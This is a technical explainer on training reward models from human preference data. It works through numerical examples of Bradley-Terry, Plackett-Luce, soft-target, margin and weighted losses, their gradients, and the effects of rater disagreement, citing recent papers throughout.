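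People's preferences can be circular. Someone might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. Pooled data can also be circular even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose three labellers rank three responses, best first, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits this data best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair when the true figure is 67%. Its average loss is then 0.693, while a model that could predict 67% for each pair would reach 0.637.

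A labeller may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Asking for a ranking hides this cycle without resolving it, because the labeller has to put the three responses in order even though any order contradicts at least one of those preferences.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows circular preferences by giving each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers. If they are (a, b) for one response and (c, d) for another, the preference score of the first over the second is ad − bc, and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping the responses reverses the score's sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

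For example, three vectors of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, form a cycle of preferences. Each has a preference score of 0.87 over the next one around the circle, which means a 70% chance of winning. Giving each response a single score could not produce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number is the same for every response, since ad − bc is then a multiple of the difference between the first numbers. Vectors with more numbers can represent any set of pairwise preferences, including cycles.

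Some earlier models also allowed cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. They took two responses as input together and predicted which would be preferred. Comparing every pair among K responses this way takes K(K−1)/2 forward passes, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first in the input. The vector method processes each response once, as a conventional reward model does.

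To test it, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with circular preferences from an existing collection of AI feedback, using criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of preferences correctly on all four, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50.0% and 62.9%. If a circle of three responses contributes all three of its pairs, a single-score model can get at most two of them right, or 67%. Because the team deliberately built the circles and tested on new pairs from the training datasets, the experiment confirms the mathematical prediction but can't show how common circular preferences are in ordinary human feedback.

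RewardBench is a better guide to ordinary use, since it tests reward models on preferences about chat, safety and reasoning. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the vector method scored 82.29% and Bradley-Terry 74.85%. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the scores were closer, at 91.90% and 90.56%. The vector scores are for the best vector length at each model size, but every length tested beat Bradley-Terry on average. The gain may not come from handling circular preferences, because a longer vector also makes the model more flexible in other ways.

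The advantage was less clear when the reward models were used to train policies. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with each kind of reward model, using two algorithms related to preference optimisation, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the trained models' responses with its own. The vector method had the higher uncorrected win rate in all 12 matched comparisons, but it also produced longer responses, which AI judges tend to favour. After correcting for length, Bradley-Terry had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12.

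The vector method also poses a practical problem for PPO, because PPO needs one reward for each response and a preference score exists only relative to another response. To get a single reward, Zhang and colleagues average a response's preference scores against several others sampled from an opponent policy, so the reward depends on the choice of opponent. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) takes a more general approach. It defines the whole learning problem in terms of a margin between two outcomes, which changes sign when they swap places, so neither outcome needs its own score.

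### Whether the other responses matter

Softmax also assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which other responses the labeller sees. The odds of choosing A over B are 0.598 to 0.220, or 2.72 to 1. Removing C and D, or adding ten more responses, wouldn't change these odds. Choice theorists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The assumption fails when two responses are nearly identical. Suppose a fifth response, E, says the same as A in slightly different words and also scores 2.0. Labellers who liked A would now split their choices between A and E, but those who preferred B would have no reason to switch, so B's share should stay at about 0.220. Softmax lowers it to 0.138 because E's strength adds to the total by which each response's strength is divided. The model assumes that a labeller's random errors in judging A and E are independent,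 but someone who overrates one will probably overrate the other.

Several samples from a single policy are often this similar, so the problem is realistic for language models. It affects the best-of-K and Plackett-Luce losses directly. Each term in the all-pairs loss uses only two responses, but the labeller saw the others while ranking them. If the presence of C changed how someone ordered A and B, as can happen when people rank many responses at once, that effect enters the all-pairs loss too. Only pairs that labellers judged separately avoid it.

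### Rankings against pairs in recent experiments

Reward models for language models are still usually trained on pairs of responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss as part of the standard recipe, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on pairs of one preferred and one rejected response. A team has to choose between losses only when it has collected rankings of more than two responses.

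An experiment in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) isolates the effect of the loss unusually well. The team trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. In each round of training, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked four sets of camera images by how close the task looked to completion. One group of reward models learned from the rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss and another with the all-pairs loss, using the same ranking lengths and number of requests. The team repeated every combination with five random seeds and measured how often the trained robot succeeded.

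| Task | 3 images: Plackett-Luce / all pairs | 4 images: Plackett-Luce / all pairs | 5 images: Plackett-Luce / all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

The all-pairs loss had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons. Only one difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold, the 26% against 7% for pressing the button with five images (p = 0.045). One such result in nine comparisons can easily occur by chance, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.405. The table therefore gives little evidence that keeping the full ranking can help, although Katkuri and colleagues cite this result as evidence that it can. The table doesn't show that the losses are equally good either, because success varied so much between seeds that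 five runs could miss a difference of ten percentage points or more.

Longer rankings brought no clear benefit. The team also trained reward models on four separate pairs of images per round, and the robots succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time on the three tasks. Four rankings of five images imply ten times as many pairs but did no better overall. Robots trained on the simulator's true reward closed the door every time and pressed the button 88% of the time, far more often than any robots trained on preferences. On those two tasks, the choice of loss probably mattered less than the quality of the rankings or some other part of the training. The study used AI rankings of images and a reinforcement learning algorithm other than PPO, so it is only indirect evidence about people ranking text.

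Katkuri and colleagues also summarise two theoretical papers that find some advantage in Plackett-Luce. Lee, Yi and Oh found that longer rankings can, in theory, reduce how much data a reward model needs if the items to rank are well chosen. But in their own experiments, splitting the same rankings into Bradley-Terry pairs was faster to compute and performed better than Plackett-Luce.

Xu and Kankanhalli studied how a small change in one probability can cause a large change in another when preferences are nearly certain. Suppose people choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 1% of the time. The odds multiply to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for A over C. If the figure for A over B rises to 99.9%, the prediction for A over C jumps to 91%. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett-Luce with longer rankings is less sensitive to such changes, although it is still fragile.

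## How the spread of ratings sets the size of a reward-model update

The gradient of the loss determines how far and in which direction each training step moves a reward model's weights. Widely spread ratings produce a larger gradient only if the loss uses the ratings as numbers, not just their order. Disagreement between raters is a separate kind of variance, and it makes the average update smaller.

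### The gradient for each score

If the labeller chose response b, the best-of-K loss is the logarithm of the total strength minus the chosen score:

loss = ln Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) − r_b

Raising the score of response i by a tiny amount δ raises the logarithm by δ × exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ). That fraction is pᵢ, the softmax probability of response i. If i is the chosen response, the second term also lowers the loss by δ. The slope is therefore the predicted probability minus the target:

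∂loss/∂rᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ

The target qᵢ is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the others.

In the all-pairs loss, each pair adds σ(gap) − 1 to the slope of the preferred response and the opposite amount to the slope of the other. The Plackett-Luce slope is the sum of the slopes from its successive picks. For the four responses that the labeller ranked B, A, C, D, the slopes are:

| Response | Score | Best of four | All pairs, mean | Plackett-Luce |
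|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +0.598 | +0.079 | +0.364 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.780 | −0.215 | −0.780 |
| C | 0.5 | +0.133 | +0.049 | +0.035 |
| D | −0.5 | +0.049 | +0.088 | +0.381 |

Training moves each score against its slope, so B's score rises and the other three fall. The slopes in each column add up to zero, because adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the loss.

The losses differ most in how they change the scores of A and D. The best-of-four loss pushes A's score down strongly, because the model gave A a 60% chance of being chosen and the labeller chose B. It barely changes the score of D, which had only a 5% chance. In the all-pairs loss, A's defeat by B adds 0.731 to the downward push on A, while its wins over C and D subtract 0.182 and 0.076. The total is 0.473, or 0.079 after dividing by the six pairs. D has no wins to offset its three defeats, so it is pushed down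 slightly more than A, even though the model already ranks D last.

The norm of a gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its size. It is 0.993 for the best-of-four loss and 0.250 for the all-pairs loss. Without the division by six, the all-pairs norm would be 1.50. A different learning rate (the multiplier that turns a gradient into a step) could cancel these differences, so they don't show that a model learns more from one loss than from another. The useful comparison is between prompts trained with the same loss.

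Even within one Plackett-Luce loss, some picks produce larger updates than others. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) points out that in long lists the correct top picks have very low probabilities, which makes the updates uneven across positions. If all scores are equal, the gradient norm is 0.995 for a pick from 100 items and 0.707 for a pick from two. In InstructGPT's longest rankings, which have nine responses, the norm falls only from 0.943 for the first pick to 0.707 for the pick from the last two.

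### Ratings as soft targets

Ratings can enter the loss through the target. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, proposed training ranking models on whole lists instead of pairs, for uses such as document retrieval. Their method, ListNet, applies softmax to the ratings as well as to the model's scores. As *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) explains, each resulting probability is the chance that an item comes first, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2021) adds a temperature T, which controls how sharply the target favours the best item. For ratings y₁ to y_K, the target and loss are:

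qᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln pᵢ

The slope is still pᵢ − qᵢ, but the target is now soft, dividing the probability among several responses. Training stops changing the scores when p equals q, which happens when every score gap equals the corresponding rating gap divided by T. With T = 2, responses rated 5 and 3 should end up one point apart in score.

Suppose a new reward model gives all K responses the same score, so every pᵢ is 1/K. When the ratings differ little compared with T, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the target is approximately:

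qᵢ ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (yᵢ − ȳ)/T]

Here ȳ is the mean rating. Each slope is therefore about −(yᵢ − ȳ)/(KT). Squaring the slopes and adding them gives:

squared gradient norm ≈ Var(y) / (KT²)

The squared norm is proportional to the variance of the ratings, so the norm is proportional to their standard deviation. The approximation works well for narrow spreads but overestimates the norm for wide ones, as these results for T = 2 show.

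| Ratings | Variance | Approximate norm | Exact norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.176 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 1.25 | 0.280 | 0.268 |
| 7, 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 0.559 | 0.479 |

From the top row to the bottom, the variance of the ratings grows by a factor of 10 and the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2, but the gradient norm grows by a factor of only 2.7. For four equally scored responses, the norm can't exceed 0.866, which it reaches when the target puts all its weight on one response.

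With soft targets, updates therefore grow with rating variance, as claimed, but less than proportionally, and the growth depends on the temperature. At T = 1, the gradient norms for the top and bottom rows are 0.344 and 0.716, so the same tenfold increase in variance only roughly doubles the gradient. As T approaches zero, the target becomes the hard label of the best-of-K loss. At very high temperatures, the target becomes almost uniform, and training pulls all the scores together.

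The relationship also weakens as the model learns. Suppose the scores of four responses have reached 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. At T = 2, if the ratings are 7, 5, 3 and 1, the gradient is zero because the scores equal the ratings divided by T. If the ratings are 5, 4, 3 and 2, the gradient norm is 0.220 because the scores are spread too widely. The gradient depends on the distance between the prediction and the target, and the rating spread measures that distance only while the scores are equal.

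Soft targets also depend on how each labeller uses the rating scale. A labeller who uses the whole scale from 1 to 7 has more influence on the early updates than one who ranks the responses in the same order but stays between 3 and 5. Subtracting each labeller's average rating would not fix this, because subtracting a constant from every rating doesn't change the softmax. Dividing by each labeller's typical spread would make their influence more equal, but it would also erase real differences in quality if one labeller saw more varied responses.

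*Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* raises a different objection, that a lower ListNet loss doesn't always mean a better order. Two responses rated 2 and 1 have targets of 0.731 and 0.269 at T = 1. Scores of 20 and 1 put them in the right order but give a loss of 5.11, while scores of 1 and 2 put them in the wrong order and give a loss of 1.04. This is a defect for a search engine, which needs only the order. With a reward model, the gaps between scores also affect later training, so a penalty for an exaggerated gap may be desirable. The wrong order still produces the larger gradient in this example, 0.462 in size for each score against 0.269, so the model corrects it faster.

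### Hard rankings

Standard reward-model training converts the ratings to a ranking before it computes the loss. With hard labels, changing the ratings can therefore affect the gradient only by changing the order or creating a tie. For example, when the model gives four ranked responses equal scores, every pair in the all-pairs loss has a predicted probability of one half. The slopes of the loss with respect to the scores, from the best response to the worst, are −0.250, −0.083, +0.083 and +0.250. The gradient norm is 0.373 whether the ratings are 5, 4, 3, 2 or 7, 5, 3, 1. With the best-of-four loss, the norm is 0.866 for both sets of ratings.

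A tie can reverse the expected relationship, so that ratings with less spread produce a larger update. The ratings 5, 4, 4 and 3 have the smallest variance in the table, but converting them to pairs and dropping the tied pair leaves five comparisons. The top response wins three of them, the bottom one loses three, and each middle response wins one and loses one. If the loss averages over these five pairs, the slopes are −0.3, 0, 0 and +0.3. Their norm is 0.424, larger than the 0.373 for ratings of 7, 5, 3 and 1.

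The gradient from any one hard label doesn't indicate how far apart the responses are, but the model can learn this from many similar pairs.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, make a similar-sounding claim about a different variance. They take pairs of responses to one prompt, calculate the probability that a model prefers one to the other, and measure how much this probability varies from pair to pair. For the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, this preference variance is 0.084, out of a possible 0.25. The calculation uses no human ratings. For DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, they prove an upper limit on the gradient that is proportional to the cube root of the preference variance. A low variance would therefore guarantee a small gradient, but the gradient could also be small when the variance is high.

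The theorem can't apply to all human-labelled data as it stands. When DPO begins, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the implied reward of every response is zero, every preference probability is one half and the preference variance is zero. The theorem's upper limit on the gradient would therefore be zero too. But if people consistently prefer one kind of response, every pair pushes the policy in the same direction with a factor of one half, so the gradient isn't zero. Guo and colleagues' second theorem adds error terms, including one for the difference between the policy's implied rewards and an outside reward model's rewards. That difference can be large at the start of training.

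Guo and colleagues' experiments support the practical advice better than their theorem does. They used an outside reward model to estimate each prompt's preference variance, and DPO gave better results on high-variance prompts than on randomly chosen or low-variance ones. In a separate test, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset. The paper describes the UltraFeedback labels as human, but they are AI feedback. The benefit could come from larger updates, but it could also come from more accurate labels, because clearly different responses are easier to label correctly.

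### When raters disagree

Rating spread is how much ratings differ between responses, while rater disagreement is how much people differ in rating the same response. Mixing the two is misleading. Suppose one person rates responses A and B at 7 and 1, and another rates them at 1 and 7. The variance of all four ratings is 9, higher than for any prompt in the table above. But both responses average 4, so the soft target is 50–50 and the gradient is zero when the reward model scores them equally.

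For a pair, let q be the share of raters who prefer A, and d the score gap, A's score minus B's. A vote for A gives a slope of σ(d) − 1 on the gap, and a vote for B gives σ(d). Their average is:

average slope = σ(d) − q

Let q be the fraction of raters who prefer the first response, and let the gap d be its reward minus the second response's. At a gap of zero, the square of the average update is (1/2 − q)², which equals 1/4 − q(1−q). The term q(1−q) is the variance of a single rater's vote, so more disagreement means a smaller average update. Training on all the votes settles where σ(d) = q, which is a gap of ln(q/(1−q)).

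| Raters preferring A | Variance of a vote | Average slope at gap zero | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.21 | −0.2 | 0.847 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.09 | −0.4 | 2.197 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | −0.5 | no finite value |

If all ten raters prefer A to B, widening the gap between their rewards always lowers the loss a little more. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so each pair on its own is unanimous. The gaps stay finite because similar pairs have conflicting labels and because training usually stops after one pass through the data.

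Label smoothing gives every pair a finite target by treating the label as less than certain. With the common setting of 0.1, the slope becomes σ(d) − 0.9, as if nine in ten raters had preferred the chosen response, and it reverses once the gap d exceeds 2.197. Obvious and contested choices get the same target, so smoothing doesn't measure disagreement. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that label smoothing lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 70.0% with one base model and from 75.2% to 74.4% with another. They suggest that it weakens updates that were already too small.

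Although votes can cancel on average, a single vote doesn't produce a smaller update because other people would have voted differently. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, work out the size of the update when training draws one person's label at random from the shares q:

average squared norm = ‖p − q‖² + 1 − ‖q‖²

The term ‖p − q‖² is the squared size of the average gradient, and 1 − ‖q‖² is the noise from drawing one label. For two equally scored responses, these terms always add up to 0.5. If 7 of 10 raters prefer A, the average gradient accounts for 0.08 and noise for 0.42. If the raters split 5–5, the full 0.5 is noise, and if they are unanimous, there is no noise. Disagreement among raters therefore makes individual updates less consistent at the start of training but doesn't change their size.

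Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the effect of disagreement on an image classifier, not a reward model, using 10,000 small images, each labeled by many people. The variance of the last layer's gradient closely followed the disagreement among annotators, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label gave a loss of 0.510 on new images, almost the same as the 0.505 from training on one freshly drawn label per image in each pass. Training on the majority label alone gave 0.728. In a reward model, using only the majority would turn a 7–3 vote into a 10–0 vote and raise the target gap from 0.847 to infinity.

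That result depends on fresh draws. When the researchers kept each label for 50 passes before drawing again, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A reward model that trains for one pass on one label per pair never gets a second draw, so it depends on similar pairs to average out the noise. A team with several votes per pair can avoid most of this noise by using the share of votes for each response as the target. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this and also has the reward model estimate both a score and a variance for each response. The loss scales the gap between the scores by the estimated variances, so a contested pair can have a large gap in average score and still have a preference probability near one half.

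Vote shares don't show why raters disagreed. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who give only limited attention to the difference between two responses. If the true reward gap is Δ and attention is β, the log odds of choosing the better response are βΔ. A 7–3 vote could come from a gap of 0.847 with full attention (β = 1) or a gap of 1.694 with half the attention (β = 0.5), and we can't tell which from the votes alone. The paper finds that if attention varies among raters, a Bradley-Terry model can learn the wrong rewards even with unlimited data.

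### From scores to weights

Training changes the network's weights, and the scores change as a result. The chain rule gives the gradient for all the weights θ:

∇loss = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ∇rᵢ

Here ∇rᵢ lists how much a slight change in each weight would change response i's score. The values of pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero, so anything that all the ∇rᵢ have in common cancels, and a weight gets no update if changing it would shift every response's score equally.

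This is easiest to see in the last layer. As Lambert explains, a reward model usually passes the language model's final hidden state, a vector h that represents the prompt and response, through a linear layer. The score is w·h + b, where w is the layer's weight vector and b is a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to w is h, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)hᵢ. This is the average representation weighted by the model's predictions, minus the average weighted by the targets. *Stochastic Top-k ListNet* (2015) gives the same formula for ListNet with a linear model.

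For a pair, the last-layer gradient is (σ(d) − q)(h_A − h_B). Its size is the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two representations. Suppose two responses to one prompt have ratings of 7 and 1, and two responses to another have ratings of 5 and 3. At T = 2 and equal scores, the prediction errors are 0.453 and 0.231. If the first two representations are 1 unit apart and the other two are 4 units apart, the last-layer gradients have sizes 0.453 and 0.924, so the prompt with the narrower rating spread gets about twice the update.

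Xie and colleagues studied this effect with hard labels. Their formula is exact for the last layer. For the rest of the network it gives only an upper limit, and only if similar representations respond similarly to changes in the weights, so they also measured full gradients. Among pairs with almost the same prediction error, the gradient norm rose with the distance between final hidden states. For Gemma-2B, this distance had a correlation of 0.93 with the full network's sensitivity to the pair. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation began at 0.68 and reached 0.93 after some training.

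On RewardBench, response pairs in the reasoning category had the closest representations and the smallest average gradients, while chat and safety pairs were much further apart. A refusal shares little text with a harmful answer, but a correct program may be almost identical to a faulty one. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, two Go programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ only in whether a function checks `j` or `n`.

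A misranked pair with a gap of −1 has a prediction error of 0.731, and a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1 has an error of 0.269. If the correctly ranked pair's representations are ten times as far apart as the misranked pair's, its last-layer gradient is 3.7 times as large. More of the update would then go toward widening the correct gap than toward fixing the misranked pair.

To reduce this imbalance, Xie and colleagues developed NormBT, which divides each pair's loss by the distance between the pair's two representations, then multiplies the result by a running average of that distance. They trained two base models on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs.

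| Base model and data | Reasoning: standard / NormBT | RewardBench average: standard / NormBT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% / 80.7% | 72.3% / 73.6% |
| Llama-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% / 76.9% | 75.2% / 77.0% |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork | 77.5% / 80.7% | 78.6% / 80.1% |
| Llama-3B, Skywork | 67.1% / 74.6% | 80.3% / 81.5% |

The gains are largest where the analysis predicts. In a separate test with five random seeds and half as much data, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2 points, with a reported uncertainty of 2.1, and safety accuracy hardly changed. NormBT was also better at picking the best of up to 402 responses, although a larger reward model judged the picks rather than people.

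Two responses can be close together because they are near-copies with no real difference in quality, and dividing by their distance would then amplify a meaningless label. Xie and colleagues trained on curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings, and they warn that noisier datasets may need more care. This warning applies to much ordinary preference data, since the responses often come from a single policy.

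Training also changes the distances between hidden states. If the hidden states could move freely, a gradient step on a pair would push the preferred response's hidden state in the direction of w and the other's in the opposite direction. The greater distance would then enlarge the last-layer gradient for the same prediction error. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much, and links this to over-optimisation. It proposes a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each batch (the examples used for one step) close to zero. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, this penalty left the RewardBench average unchanged at 72.2%, but RewardBench measures accuracy on fixed pairs, not resistance to over-optimisation.

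### Curvature as a variance

The slope changes as the scores move, and the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, records how fast. For a softmax loss, it is:

H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the others are −pᵢpⱼ. In the example with four responses, the entry for A is 0.598 × 0.402 = 0.240, and the entry for A and B is −0.598 × 0.220 = −0.131. Raising A's score by 0.1 would therefore raise A's slope by about 0.024 and lower B's by about 0.013.

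This table is also the covariance matrix for drawing one response at random with the model's probabilities p and writing 1 for that response and 0 for the rest. The variance of response i's entry is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and any two entries have negative covariance because only one response can be drawn. The curvature of the loss along any change in the scores is the variance of that change across the responses, weighted by p. A change that adds the same amount to every score has zero variance, so the loss is flat in that direction.

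The ratings and labels affect the slope but do not appear in H, so at given scores the curvature depends only on the model's uncertainty. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, the noise from drawing random labels has covariance diag(q) − qqᵀ, which is the formula for H with the raters' shares q in place of the model's probabilities. The two matrices are equal only when the model's predictions match the raters' shares.

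At equal scores, the gap between a soft target and the prediction is approximately H times the ratings divided by T. Because H is a covariance, the loss that training can remove, which is the KL divergence of the target from the prediction, is about Var(y)/(2T²). This loss therefore grows roughly with the variance of the ratings, while the gradient grows roughly with their standard deviation. At T = 2, the removable loss is 0.061 for ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 0.439 for 7, 5, 3, 1, about seven times as large, while the gradient is 2.7 times as large.

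For a pair, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. It falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) multiplies this curvature by the outer product of h_A − h_B with itself, where h_A and h_B are the model's representations of the two responses. This gives the pair's Fisher information, which measures how precisely the last layer's weights can be estimated from the pair's label. A pair is most informative when its representations are far apart and p is near 0.5. The paper compares a pair with a predictable winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

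They used this measure to choose which pairs people should label, and compared eight selection methods on two datasets with three language models. The two methods based on the Fisher information of the last layer performed best and most consistently. This result is compatible with the finding that an even split among raters gives an average update of zero. A zero average can mean that the model has the right gap, and many more votes at 50–50 would make its estimate of the gap more precise.

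*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows where this reasoning can fail. If raters barely attend to the difference between two responses, their votes are close to 50–50 and p(1 − p) is near its maximum, but the votes carry almost no information about the true reward gap. The information about reward in each label is proportional to the square of attention, so at an even split, halving attention leaves a vote with a quarter of the information. A method that looks for uncertain pairs could therefore use much of its labeling budget on pairs that raters don't examine closely.

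### What Adam removes

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight. It keeps running averages of the weight's recent gradients and of their squares. The step is the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average square. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the step stays almost the same.

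Adam removes most of the effect of any factor that multiplies every prompt's gradient equally. If every ranking has four responses, it makes almost no difference whether the all-pairs loss sums or averages the six pair losses. Lowering the temperature enlarges the early gradients of all prompts, and Adam cancels much of that too, but the lower temperature still leads to wider score gaps at the end of training.

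Adam rescales the gradients after they have been summed over a batch, so it doesn't equalise the prompts' contributions. Suppose two prompts in a batch push one weight in the same direction, with gradients of 0.479 and 0.176. The prompt with the wider rating spread supplies 73% of the total, both before and after the rescaling. If rankings have different lengths, adding instead of averaging still gives longer rankings more weight. A batch with unusually large gradients can also still produce a larger step than neighbouring batches, because Adam's running averages adjust gradually.

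The same applies to representation distance. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which accumulates recent gradients without dividing by their size. With Adam, a general increase in distances during training would matter less, but distant pairs would still affect the update more than close ones in the same batch. Their results don't show how much of NormBT's advantage would remain under Adam. They also tested gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole batch's gradient. It raised the reasoning score from 75.4% to 78.0% in a single run, compared with 80.7% for NormBT.

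Rater disagreement still reduces Adam's steps, because noise raises the average squared gradient but not the average gradient. For an idealised weight that every pair affects equally, with all gaps at zero and raters split 7–3 on every pair, the average gradient is 0.2 in size. With one vote per step, the root of the average square is 0.5, so the step is 40% of its size with unanimous raters. With 32 votes per step, much of the noise cancels in the batch average before Adam squares the gradient, and the step is 93% of the unanimous size. Batch size therefore affects how much disagreement slows training, but not the final gap of 0.847.

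## Losses that record how much better one response is

The standard loss uses only the order of the responses, so it ignores how much better one is than another. Teams that have asked labellers to rate this difference can use the ratings in three main ways. They can put a margin inside the logistic function, multiply each pair's loss by a weight, or train the reward model to predict the ratings directly.

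### One pair under each loss

Let d be the preferred response's score minus the other's, and let m measure the strength of the preference, with 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". The plain Bradley-Terry loss, −ln σ(d), does not use m.

Meta subtracted a margin from the gap in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open chat models:

margin loss = −ln σ(d − m)

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logarithm and called the result scaled Bradley-Terry:

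weighted loss = −m ln σ(d)

Regression doesn't compare the responses at all. The loss is the squared difference between each score r and the rating y that people gave, here averaged over two responses:

regression loss = ½[(r₁ − y₁)² + (r₂ − y₂)²]

Suppose the reward model scores two responses 3 and 2, so the gap is 1. For the regression, let "slightly better" mean ratings of 3 and 2, and "much better" ratings of 4 and 1. These choices are realistic because in Wang and colleagues' data, 58% of slight preferences had a one-point difference in helpfulness ratings, and 93% of strong ones had a difference of three or four. The slopes below are with respect to the gap, with the average of the two scores held fixed.

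| Loss | "Slightly better": loss / slope | "Much better": loss / slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 / −0.269 | 0.313 / −0.269 |
| Margin | 0.693 / −0.500 | 2.127 / −0.881 |
| Weight | 0.313 / −0.269 | 0.940 / −0.807 |
| Regression | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |

At this gap, the margin and the weight push a "much better" pair apart about equally hard, but at other gaps their slopes for that label differ.

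| Score gap | Plain | Margin | Weight | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.731 | −0.982 | −2.193 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.881 | −0.807 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.047 | −0.500 | −0.142 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.007 | −0.119 | −0.020 | +1 |

The margin makes the loss keep pushing the two scores apart at wider gaps. The plain loss has a slope of −0.5 at a gap of 0, and the margin loss has that slope at a gap of 3. The weight triples the plain slope everywhere, so the push fades over the same range of gaps as before, but a pair in the wrong order gets a much larger correction. The margin loss can't correct such a pair as strongly, because its slope never exceeds 1 in size. Only the regression loss has a slope that changes sign, so it narrows a gap that has become too wide.

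Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is high (2.127) even though the model ranks this pair correctly, which could lead training away from correct predictions. This can't happen for the pair itself, because the slope of the loss still widens the gap in the right direction. However, other pairs in the batch get a smaller share of the update.

Papers name these losses inconsistently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls one of its baselines a Bradley-Terry loss with margin, but the formula multiplies the loss by a weight, so it is the weighted version. The paper follows INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model for which GPT-4o labelled each pair 1, 3 or 10. With those labels as weights, one "much better" pair counts as much as ten "slightly better" ones.

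### Where the gap settles

When every label favours the same response, the plain, margin and weighted losses keep widening the gap between the two rewards without limit. When labels conflict, each loss settles at a finite gap. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A. For the regression, let a slight preference mean a rating difference of 1 and a strong one a difference of 3.

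| Votes | Plain | Weight | Margin | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 slightly for A, 3 slightly for B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.40 |
| 7 strongly for A, 3 strongly for B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.29 | 1.20 |
| 7 slightly for A, 3 strongly for B | 0.85 | −0.25 | 1.31 | −0.20 |

If all the raters report the same strength of preference, a weight doesn't change the target score gap, but a margin increases it. With a margin, the gap no longer gives the share of people who would prefer A. For example, if the true share is 70% and the margin raises the gap to 3.29, the Bradley-Terry model converts that gap to 96%.

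In the last row, the losses favor different responses. The weighted loss gives A a total weight of seven and B a total of nine, so B scores higher even though fewer people chose it. The margin loss still scores A higher, because each vote for B contributes at most 1 to the gradient on the score difference. The choice of loss therefore determines whether a few strong preferences can outweigh a larger number of mild ones.

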